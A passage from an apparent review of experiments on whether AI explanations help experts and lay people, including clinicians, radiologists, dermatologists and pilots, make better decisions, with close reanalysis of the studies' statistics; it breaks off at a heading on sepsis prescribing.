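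In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the tool's main value was a quick overview of information they normally have to gather from several places. Even the plain table gave them this overview. The pilots disagreed about recommendations, which 17 found helpful or wanted and 11 rejected or found unhelpful. Everyone accepted the hints, but seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

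Only three pilots asked why the tool had recommended a particular airport, which is the kind of explanation XAI researchers usually study. Seventeen asked what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve, because they wanted to know whether the information suited their purpose.

Some suggested that the tool should show its recommendation only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to good practice in the cockpit, where the captain lets the first officer speak first. A captain who announces a preference first may get agreement instead of a second opinion, and is less likely to hear about a mistake.

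## Do experts and novices respond differently to the same explanation?

Most experiments tested either experts or lay people, so comparing their results doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. If highlighted words mislead crowd workers and heatmaps help factory workers, the difference could come from who took part, what they had to do or what the explanation showed. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers have to give people with different levels of it the same task and the same explanation. Senoner and colleagues did this with circuit boards and found that heatmaps helped lay people almost as much as factory workers. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons, but in the largest of them the lay people and the physicians did different tasks.

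### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. They concluded that LLM explanations mislead lay people when the AI is wrong, while physicians resist the AI's errors. The 2025 paper is a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

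The lay participants read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians and students saw 12 photographs of many different skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each, in order. The AI was right on 10 of each lay person's 12 images and on an average of 9.5 of each physician's.

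All participants saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or an LLM explanation. To produce the LLM explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, their own AI's diagnosis and asked it to give reasons for that diagnosis based on the photograph. GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

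The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some first answered without it (human-first) and others with it (AI-first). The AI-first groups answered a second time after the output had disappeared. This made eight combinations of output and order. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 78 lay people and 19 physicians.

### LLM explanations made lay people follow the AI more

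Lay people classified 69.7% of images correctly without AI and 75.8% with it. They improved almost entirely by mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer, and did not get significantly better at recognising melanomas.

The table shows how each kind of output changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often the AI would have to be right for the gains and losses to cancel out.

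| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change across all images | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With an LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

For LLM explanations, the accuracy formula gives a net gain of (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. If the AI were right only 61% of the time, the gains from its correct predictions and the losses from its wrong ones would cancel out. If it were less accurate than that, people would do better alone. This assumes people would react to each prediction the same way if the AI failed more often, but they might become more careful.

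In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes study co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that lay people did better because they relied more on the models, and the researchers had trained very good models for this task.

The break-even accuracy is nearly the same for all four kinds of output. Compared with the prediction alone, LLM explanations increased the gain from right answers by about half and the loss from wrong ones by slightly less. They made people follow the AI more often but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was right. This is close to what the persuasion view predicts.

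The statistical support is moderate. The difference between the effects of right and wrong predictions was significantly larger with LLM explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* ≈ 0.03). But the extra gain from right predictions, the extra loss from wrong ones, and the 2.9-point advantage across all images were not individually significant.

Other results suggest that fluent text persuaded lay people even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. Among poorly rated explanations of correct predictions, LLM text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps did and 9 points more than showing similar images did. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the LLM explanation was that the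 mole's two halves did not match. The observation was reasonable, but a lay person could not know that harmless moles sometimes look like this.

### Why wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy

Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of images and included it among their three guesses for 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever kind of output they saw. Consistent with the checking view, Xu says in Zewe's article that clinicians catch bad reasons because they already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's reasons with their training.

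Without AI, the physicians' accuracy was already too low for wrong advice to reduce it much. They averaged 11.5%, and if they did no better than that on the images the AI got wrong, adopting every wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot.

Most changes of mind would not have affected the accuracy score. For example, a physician might first diagnose psoriasis, then switch to the AI's suggestion of Lyme disease, when the patient really had pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. Both diagnoses are wrong, so the switch would not change the score. A better measure of persuasion would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

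The physicians also made little use of good advice. By the accuracy formula, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 40% of the cases that the AI got right. The much larger rise in their three-guess score suggests that many listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, below their own. People who rarely put the AI's answer first will also rarely put its errors first, even if they don't recognise the errors.

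The physicians and the lay people also saw different explanations. The researchers asked GPT-4V to write one set for a lay person and the other for a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology. Because the task, the diseases and the explanations all differed between the two groups, comparing them cannot show what effect expertise had.

### Did explanations help or hinder the physicians?

On average, LLM explanations helped physicians least. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with LLM explanations to 4.4 points better. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but this is true only of the averages.

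The results also offer little evidence that explanations protected physicians from the AI's errors. When the AI was right, physicians with LLM explanations gained 10 points less than those with the bare prediction (*p* ≈ 0.11). When it was wrong, the two groups differed by less than 3 points (*p* ≈ 0.65). If LLM explanations had any effect, they may have led physicians to use correct advice less.

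The results for confidence are more favourable. Physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with LLM explanations than without AI. When the AI was wrong, their confidence was also a better guide with LLM explanations than with the other kinds of output, while lay people showed the opposite pattern. Physicians may therefore have used the explanations to judge how sure to be, even when the explanations did not change their diagnosis. But only about 40 physicians saw LLM explanations in either order, and the difference in tasks also affects the comparison with lay people.

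### Medical students are a fairer comparison

The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, with the same kinds of output. Xu and colleagues compared the share of each group that was "deferential", meaning never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for self-rated knowledge of skin disease, years of experience and other characteristics, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who rated their knowledge of skin disease higher.

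This is better evidence for an effect of expertise than the comparison with lay people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from a lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two images that it got wrong would have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both and being counted as deferential. Students who know less dermatology are more likely to miss both images whatever the AI suggests. The adjustment for self-rated knowledge helps, but it doesn't replace a measure of how well each person did without the AI.

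The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%. The definition of deference would produce some of this difference by itself, because less skilled people are less likely to be right on the images the AI gets wrong. Still, people who rely heavily on AI may well be those who most need help, as the researchers suggest.

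Columbia DBMI writes that physicians' resilience increased directly with clinical experience, but the pattern in the preprint is less regular. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were significantly less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not. People who did better on three short reasoning puzzles were also less often deferential, so clinical knowledge may not be the only factor. The analysis of physicians includes an age group under 18, which suggests that at least one person entered false or mistaken details.

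The comparison between students and physicians also combines all four kinds of output. It can therefore suggest that students deferred to the AI more often, but it can't show that LLM explanations misled them more than a bare prediction would have. Xu and colleagues claim in their discussion that the explanations did mislead students more, but they don't report a test of this.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading the same X-rays

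Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine review the same eight chest X-rays with the same advice. The advice for each X-ray was a suggested diagnosis and a written list of findings that supported it. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong, and the researchers wrote plausible findings to support the wrong ones.

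Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source did not significantly affect accuracy, while the advice itself had a large effect, as the table shows.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
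| Average accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Average accuracy with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |

The two averages can be calculated from the other figures that Gaube and colleagues report. For example, 28% of radiologists rejected both wrong diagnoses and 44% rejected one of the two, so radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses overall.

Radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than the less specialised physicians did, but still accepted about half of it. They were also more accurate when the advice was right. Accuracy was about 40 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for radiologists, and about 38 points higher for the others, so expertise raised accuracy without making it depend less on the quality of the advice.

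The radiologists did notice bad advice more clearly than the other physicians. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, compared with a gap of only 0.4 points for the other physicians. Wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss them. Many physicians evidently did not look closely enough at these areas, though knowing that abnormalities are often missed there should help them check advice.

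The scoring was generous because it counted physicians as correct if they rejected a wrong diagnosis, whatever they suggested instead. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the errors may have come from the difficulty of the cases. Because every diagnosis came with written findings, the experiment shows how two groups responded to the same explained advice, but not what effect the findings had.

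### Did arrows help non-radiologists more?

In a 2023 experiment with the same X-rays, Gaube and colleagues varied the explanation. All the advice was correct this time, and half the X-rays each physician saw had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians. Accuracy was higher with the arrows, by 5.66 points among the non-radiologists (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (*p* = 0.120).

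The paper's title says that non-task experts benefit from explanations, but a significant result for them and a non-significant one for radiologists do not show that the effects differ between the two groups. The researchers' statistical model estimated a single effect of arrows for both groups and did not test whether it depended on expertise. A rough calculation from the two *p*-values puts the difference between the effects at 2.25 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

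The radiologists also had less room to improve. They agreed with 88% of the correct diagnoses shown without arrows and labelled as coming from a human, and with almost 95% of those shown with arrows and labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, where more radiologists made mistakes, arrows seemed to help them considerably too. The benefit may therefore depend on how difficult the reader finds a case, which is related to expertise but not the same thing.

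Every diagnosis was right, so a physician who agreed with all of them would have scored 100%. The arrows may therefore only have made the advice more convincing.

### Smaller comparisons and older expert systems

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise, usually defined by years of experience or level of training. AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. In five of the ten studies that measured behaviour, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did. The other five found no clear relationship.

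Much of this variation could come from how well people perform without help. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI gains by following it more, while one who is more accurate can lose. Two studies in the review, including the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, found that experts followed wrong advice less often. However, few of the studies examined expertise and explanations together. One that did found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. The checking view predicts this kind of result, since users must rely more on their own knowledge when a recommendation is uncertain.

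In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged an image on its own, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 sets of images in the experiment.

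Feedback from the AI improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or, among students, when the images showed an abnormality. Both groups' trust in the system fell during the experiment. Everyone saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis. This unusual order is useful because the heatmap could influence people before they knew the diagnosis. But because the order never varied and each participant judged only three sets of images, the experiment gives only weak evidence about how experience changes the effect of either kind of feedback.

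Researchers were studying how experts and novices respond to explanations long before modern machine learning. The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s applied rules written by specialists, so they could explain an answer by showing the rules they had used. Vicky Arnold and colleagues (*MIS Quarterly*, 2006) had experts and novices use such a system for insolvency decisions. Users were more likely to follow its recommendations when explanations were available. Novices made more use of explanations offered before the recommendation, while experts mainly used those that came after it.

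That difference suggests that novices wanted help understanding the task, while experts wanted to know how the system had reached its conclusion. It also means that two groups with access to the same explanations may read different ones. Most recent experiments show everyone the explanation, so they measure its effect on people who might not have chosen to read it. The comparison with modern systems is limited because an expert system's rules produced its answer, while an LLM's explanation may have little connection with how the LLM reached its answer.

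### Seeing the AI's answer first

If experts check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, they should check it less well when the AI answers first. Xu and colleagues found some signs of this. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants averaged 8.4 points higher in the AI-first groups. Among physicians, the largest increase was with LLM explanations, and Columbia DBMI describes this 19-point rise as "particularly strong deference".

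The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. After adjustment for differences between participants, the increase among physicians with LLM explanations was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6), which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The prediction alone produced almost no change, but the preprint reports no significant difference between the kinds of output. The measure of deference also counts many unskilled but independent physicians as deferential.

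Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's suggestion made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Answering first left lay people 0.5 points higher and physicians 2 points lower. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their findings "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They argue that an early suggestion can fix people's attention on one answer, which is plausible, but their accuracy figures show no benefit from delaying the suggestion.

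Answering first can also hurt performance if people cling to a wrong diagnosis, and the physicians in this experiment were much less accurate than the AI. The review of 45 clinician studies included one study of order, by Cabitza and colleagues, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Lay participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also benefited less from good advice when they had to think first.

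Whether the human or the AI should go first probably depends on which is more accurate and which errors matter most. A human-first procedure is more useful to a specialist who is about as accurate as the AI than to a generalist who rarely knows the answer. This is untested, because none of these experiments compared the two orders for specialists and generalists on the same cases, with and without explanations.

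### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give experts and novices the same cases and identically worded explanations. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign some people to see only the AI's answer and others to see the answer with an explanation. Both groups would need to see many right and many wrong answers, since researchers can learn little about how people handle errors from two wrong answers per person.

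The cases would have to be neither too easy nor too hard for either group. Explanations cannot much help experts who are nearly always right alone, and bad advice cannot much hurt experts who are nearly always wrong. Researchers should also record which diagnosis people adopt, so that someone who switches from a different wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer is counted as following the AI.

They would then have to test directly whether the explanation's effect differs between the groups, and decide in advance how to measure that difference. In the circuit-board experiments, for example, heatmaps raised the share of wrong predictions that people overruled by 13.3 percentage points among lay people and 10.5 among factory workers, but removed a larger share of the factory workers' mistakes. Either group can therefore appear to have gained more, depending on the measure.

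Testing whether experts and novices respond differently requires large samples. If arrows really help non-radiologists 2.25 points more than radiologists, an experiment like the one from 2023 would need more than 4,000 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each physician judge more cases, or looking only for differences large enough to matter in practice, would reduce that number.

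Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be experts, and experts differ from novices in other ways, such as age and confidence. They can partly address this by testing the same people inside and outside their specialty. For example, chest radiologists and bone radiologists could each read both kinds of image, with and without explanations, so that each person is an expert on some cases and closer to a novice on others.

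## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions beyond the AI's answer alone?

To find out whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, researchers have to compare explained AI with the AI's answers alone. A comparison with no AI combines two effects:

benefit of explained AI over no AI = benefit of the AI's answer + further benefit of the explanation

Some researchers measure only the combined effect of the AI's answer and its explanation, then credit all of it to the explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images twice, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the researchers credited the heatmaps. But a heatmap over a tumour also shows that the model found something. Unless the radiologists already knew the model's answers in the first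 round, some of the gain may have come from the answers. The radiologists also read about 25% faster in the second round, perhaps because they had seen the scans before.

### Estimating the age of a foetus

Nicolson and colleagues ran their experiment in three stages to separate the effect of the AI's explanations from that of its answer. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a foetus from each of 65 ultrasound images of the head. They first worked without the AI. At least a day later, they judged the images again with the AI model's answer, a range of about two weeks. At least a day after that, they judged them a third time with both the answer and explanations, which showed matching parts of training images.

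The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the AI's answer and 14.3 days with the explanation added. The first improvement was statistically significant, but the second was not (*p* = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had always used its estimate.

The test behind that *p*-value treats the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Nicolson and colleagues also list how much each clinician's error changed, which allows a more sensitive test that compares each clinician with themselves. By that calculation, explanations reduced the average error by 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse (*p* ≈ 0.35). With ten participants, the experiment cannot show whether explanations did nothing or increased the 7.8-day gain from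 the AI's answer by more than half.

The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians. Six made smaller errors with explanations and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and that clinician's error shrank by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69% with explanations, and the error grew by 4.4 days. Both changes in error make sense, since the model was much more accurate than the clinicians. On average, however, reliance on the model barely changed, with a weight of advice of 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them.

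None of the factors measured beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. But with only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a useful predictor. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved (*r* = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Some of the individual changes may also be due to chance. Nobody judged the images a third time with the AI's answer alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each person's error would have changed without explanations.

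The experiment gives only limited evidence about experts because of the task it used. Nobody is trained to date a pregnancy by eye, so even these well-qualified clinicians had no long experience of the task to check the explanations against.

### Grading brain tumours

Neurosurgeons, by contrast, judge brain tumours routinely. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 of them in Canada, including 21 still in specialist training, for *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. Each read 25 MRI scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and classified the tumour as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For every scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and answered again, then saw a heatmap and gave a final answer.

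The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with the AI's answer, a significant improvement (*p* = 0.002). Adding the heatmap raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain (*p* = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans, and the neurosurgeons did not significantly outperform it even with heatmaps.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often the neurosurgeons were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Their counts, which cover 759 decisions at each step, give these percentages:

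| What the neurosurgeon had seen | Accuracy when the AI was right (*R*) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (*W*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| Scan and AI's answer | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| Scan, AI's answer and heatmap | 91.9% | 48.3% |

The AI's answer raised *R* and lowered *W*, as explanations would under the persuasion view. It changed 44 decisions, 36 of them for the better. The heatmap then changed only 13 decisions; nine became right and four became wrong. There was therefore little sign that the heatmap persuaded the neurosurgeons or helped them catch errors.

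Their comments suggest why. The heatmaps often coloured only part of a tumour's edge, or areas outside the tumour, without showing what the model had found there. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch represented dead tissue at the tumour's centre, then noticed that the heatmap had left out a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere. "I don't know, it's just confusing," the neurosurgeon said. Unfaithful heatmaps are less likely than usual to be the cause, because Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one that best reflected how the model reached its answers.

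The procedure may also have made the heatmaps look less useful than they were. By the time a heatmap appeared, the neurosurgeon had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change again. Many probably saw no need to, since they and the AI still disagreed on only 100 of the 759 decisions. Neurosurgeons were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, and about two thirds wanted one for fewer than 30% of scans. An explanation that helps only in disagreements would raise average accuracy only slightly, even if it were valuable in those cases.

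### Diagnosing melanoma

The clearest gain among the experiments here came from explanations that used dermatologists' own diagnostic criteria. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 close-up images of skin, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with the same diagnosis and an explanation that named a recognised visual sign and outlined where it appeared.

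Dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (*p* = 0.013). This amounts to less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The gain did not vary with experience.

This comparison has the right baseline, but the order of the two rounds weakens it. According to the 2024 preprint by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, the dermatologists saw the same images in the same sequence at least two weeks apart, always with explanations in the second round. The researchers argue that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes memory a less likely cause of the gain. But the dermatologists could still have improved through practice or taken more care the second time, and the gain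 was small enough, at 2.8 points, for either to matter. A second group that saw only the AI's diagnosis in both rounds would have shown how much dermatologists improve without explanations.

The same researchers had found no significant gain in an earlier experiment with a similar system. The earlier system showed every explanation its model produced, including low-confidence ones, while the newer system showed only the most confident ones. The newer model was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. Any of these changes could account for the better result.

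Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists examined the screen more when they disagreed with the AI, both with and without explanations. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7, though this increase may only reflect having more on the screen to look at. In this analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the AI in 109 of 753 decisions without explanations and 95 of 753 with them. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from following a good model more often rather than from catching its errors.

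### Strep throat advice that was always right

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain, but its baseline was a different kind of advice. Strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics, is hard to tell from a viral sore throat without a test. The researchers asked 121 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose it from a photograph of the throat and a list of symptoms.

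The clinicians first judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the risk of strep from age and symptoms. They then judged four others with advice from a mock AI system. One group saw how accurate the AI and the usual strep test were. A second saw feature weights for signs such as redness and pus. A third saw photographs of two similar patients with the same diagnosis and two patients with the opposite one. The AI was always right, but the clinicians did not know this.

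| What the clinicians saw | Recognised strep | Recognised no strep | Right overall | Wanted a test for patients without strep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 45% |
| AI with feature weights | 60% | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 76% | 40% |

The increase from 10% to about 60% is weak evidence about the effect of explanations. For patients who had strep, the Centor score gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, so a clinician who trusted it would answer "no strep". The AI displayed "positive" or "negative". Much of the increase could come from replacing a low probability with a definite, correct answer.

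The group shown accuracy figures comes closest to getting the AI's answer alone, because those figures describe the system in general and don't explain a particular diagnosis. Compared with that group, clinicians who saw feature weights did somewhat worse and those who saw similar cases did somewhat better, but neither difference in overall accuracy was significant. Clinicians who saw similar cases did significantly better than those who saw feature weights (*p* = 0.004).

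Even that result cannot show that similar cases helped clinicians judge whether the advice was right, because the AI was never wrong in either this experiment or the one with annotated X-rays. The researchers also chose the similar cases by hand, so the photographs may have supported the diagnosis better than ones chosen by a real system would.

Clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI, but they also wanted a confirmatory test for more of the patients without strep than when they used the Centor score. This increase was not significant when the AI showed similar cases. For a telehealth service meant to spare patients a trip to a clinic, the extra tests would cancel some of the benefit.

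### How many studies find a gain?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

This figure doesn't show how often explanations improved on the AI's answer alone, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted either no AI or unexplained AI as the baseline. Some of the 23 studies therefore measured the combined benefit of the answer and the explanation. For instance, they count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit, although they note elsewhere in the review that the heatmap made no significant difference.

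Most of the studies were also small. In 33 of the 51, ten or fewer clinicians took part, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Their rating depends partly on size, since they classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Even so, the contrast between the eight and the rest is striking. By the review's account, most of the eight mainly measured whether people understood, liked or trusted the explanations. Three bear directly on whether clinicians made better diagnoses, and none of them found that explanations helped:

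- The 35 neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from heatmaps.
- In an experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added more detail to the explanations, compared with receiving the simplest form of AI advice.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps while checking chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, and they did not change their diagnoses.

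Physicians in the emergency department study saw the prediction and the heatmap together, so the result reflects the effect of the AI system as a whole. All three studies used explanations that mainly showed locations in an image, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of explanation. Still, if explanations reliably produced large gains, the better studies should have detected some.

### When do explanations help?

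Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and clinical concepts are more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. Their strongest support for examples is an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps. Among clinicians, the positive results come from small groups. In one study, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar cases. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with explanations based on clinical concepts. Two other studies, each with ten radiologists, found heatmap-style explanations of little use for detecting prostate tumours.

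The experiments described above do not fully match the ranking. Example-based explanations brought the sonographers no clear gain, whereas heatmaps did help the radiologists who looked for lung lesions in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. The kind of explanation probably matters less than whether it gives the clinician information they lack. The neurosurgeons could already see the tumour and needed to know its grade, which a map of where the model was sensitive did not tell them. A marked location is more useful when the hard part is finding an abnormality. That would fit the results for the annotated X-rays, where arrows seemed to help radiologists most on the hardest image.

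The gain from explanations therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with the difficulty of the case. On easy cases, clinicians have little room to improve. The sonographers had plenty of room, but they lacked the skill to judge whether two small parts of an ultrasound image matched. Explanations seem most likely to help with cases of intermediate difficulty, which clinicians sometimes get wrong but can judge correctly once they know what to look for. This is an inference from experiments on different tasks, since none of them tested the same explanation on enough easy, moderate and hard cases.

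The results fit better with the idea that explanations help more when clinicians can easily check them. A dermatologist who reads the name of a visual sign and sees its outline can look at the skin and decide whether the sign is there. The neurosurgeons were shown a location but not the name of a sign, and Jin and colleagues recommend that future systems provide both. Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment supports this recommendation, because participants found a written explanation with a heatmap more useful than either alone. One sonographer complained that the model had highlighted a part of the skull where the image was too distorted to interpret by eye, so presenting that explanation more carefully would not have made it possible to check.

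The breast cancer experiment is an exception. Clinicians' accuracy fell when the researchers added maps of suspected tumours, even though such maps give clinicians something specific to check. The clinicians also found the more detailed explanations harder to understand, so the extra information may have distracted them from the scan. An experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms also suggests that showing a location is not enough. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made them less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

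## Does clinicians' trust in an explained system match what they do?

Clinicians often say they want explanations, even when explanations hardly change their decisions. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten UK radiologists to each judge how far lung cancer had spread in three patients. They gave their own answer, saw a mock AI system's recommendation, and then saw an explanation. For each of three kinds of explanation, at least eight of the ten said they would be more likely to adopt a system that gave it than one that gave no reasons. But only one radiologist changed an answer after seeing an explanation. Pilots also said in interviews that they wanted reasons, but few of those who tried the diversion tool asked for any.

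An explanation can be useful without changing a decision, for instance by confirming a correct one. But clinicians saying they approve of explanations isn't enough to show that the explanations affect what they do.

### Do explanations raise trust?

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, searched the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies. Five reported that explanations raised clinicians' trust and three found no effect, although one of those three was inconclusive. The other two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

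These counts are weak evidence of how much explanations matter, because the studies were small or measured trust loosely. Some of the positive results come from asking clinicians for their opinion, which is weaker evidence than comparing their trust in a system with and without explanations. Evans and colleagues, for example, asked pathology professionals whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. Of the studies that found no effect, one involved only two physicians, and another used 13 radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust.

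The earlier melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), was larger. Its 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an added explanation that named and outlined visual signs. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant gain. The researchers report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

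Those percentages make the changes look larger than they were. On the ten-point scale, average trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, an increase of roughly 3.5% in each. The published figures appear to be averages of the percentage change for each image. That method gives rises more weight than falls, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% rise, while a change from 4 to 2 counts as a 50% fall.

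The explanations always came last, and the AI's confidence score first appeared with them, so some of the extra trust could come from familiarity or from the score. But the score did not help clinicians decide when to trust the system. With explanations, their average trust was 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not.

Experience may also affect trust. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists to read 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that gave written explanations. The residents' trust in such systems rose, while the specialists' trust did not change significantly. Everyone saw explanations, so the rise could have come from using the system rather than from the explanations. Nor was the rise clearly justified, because the AI was wrong in 30% of cases and 40% of its explanations were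 incorrect or not fully relevant.

### Prescribing for sepsis

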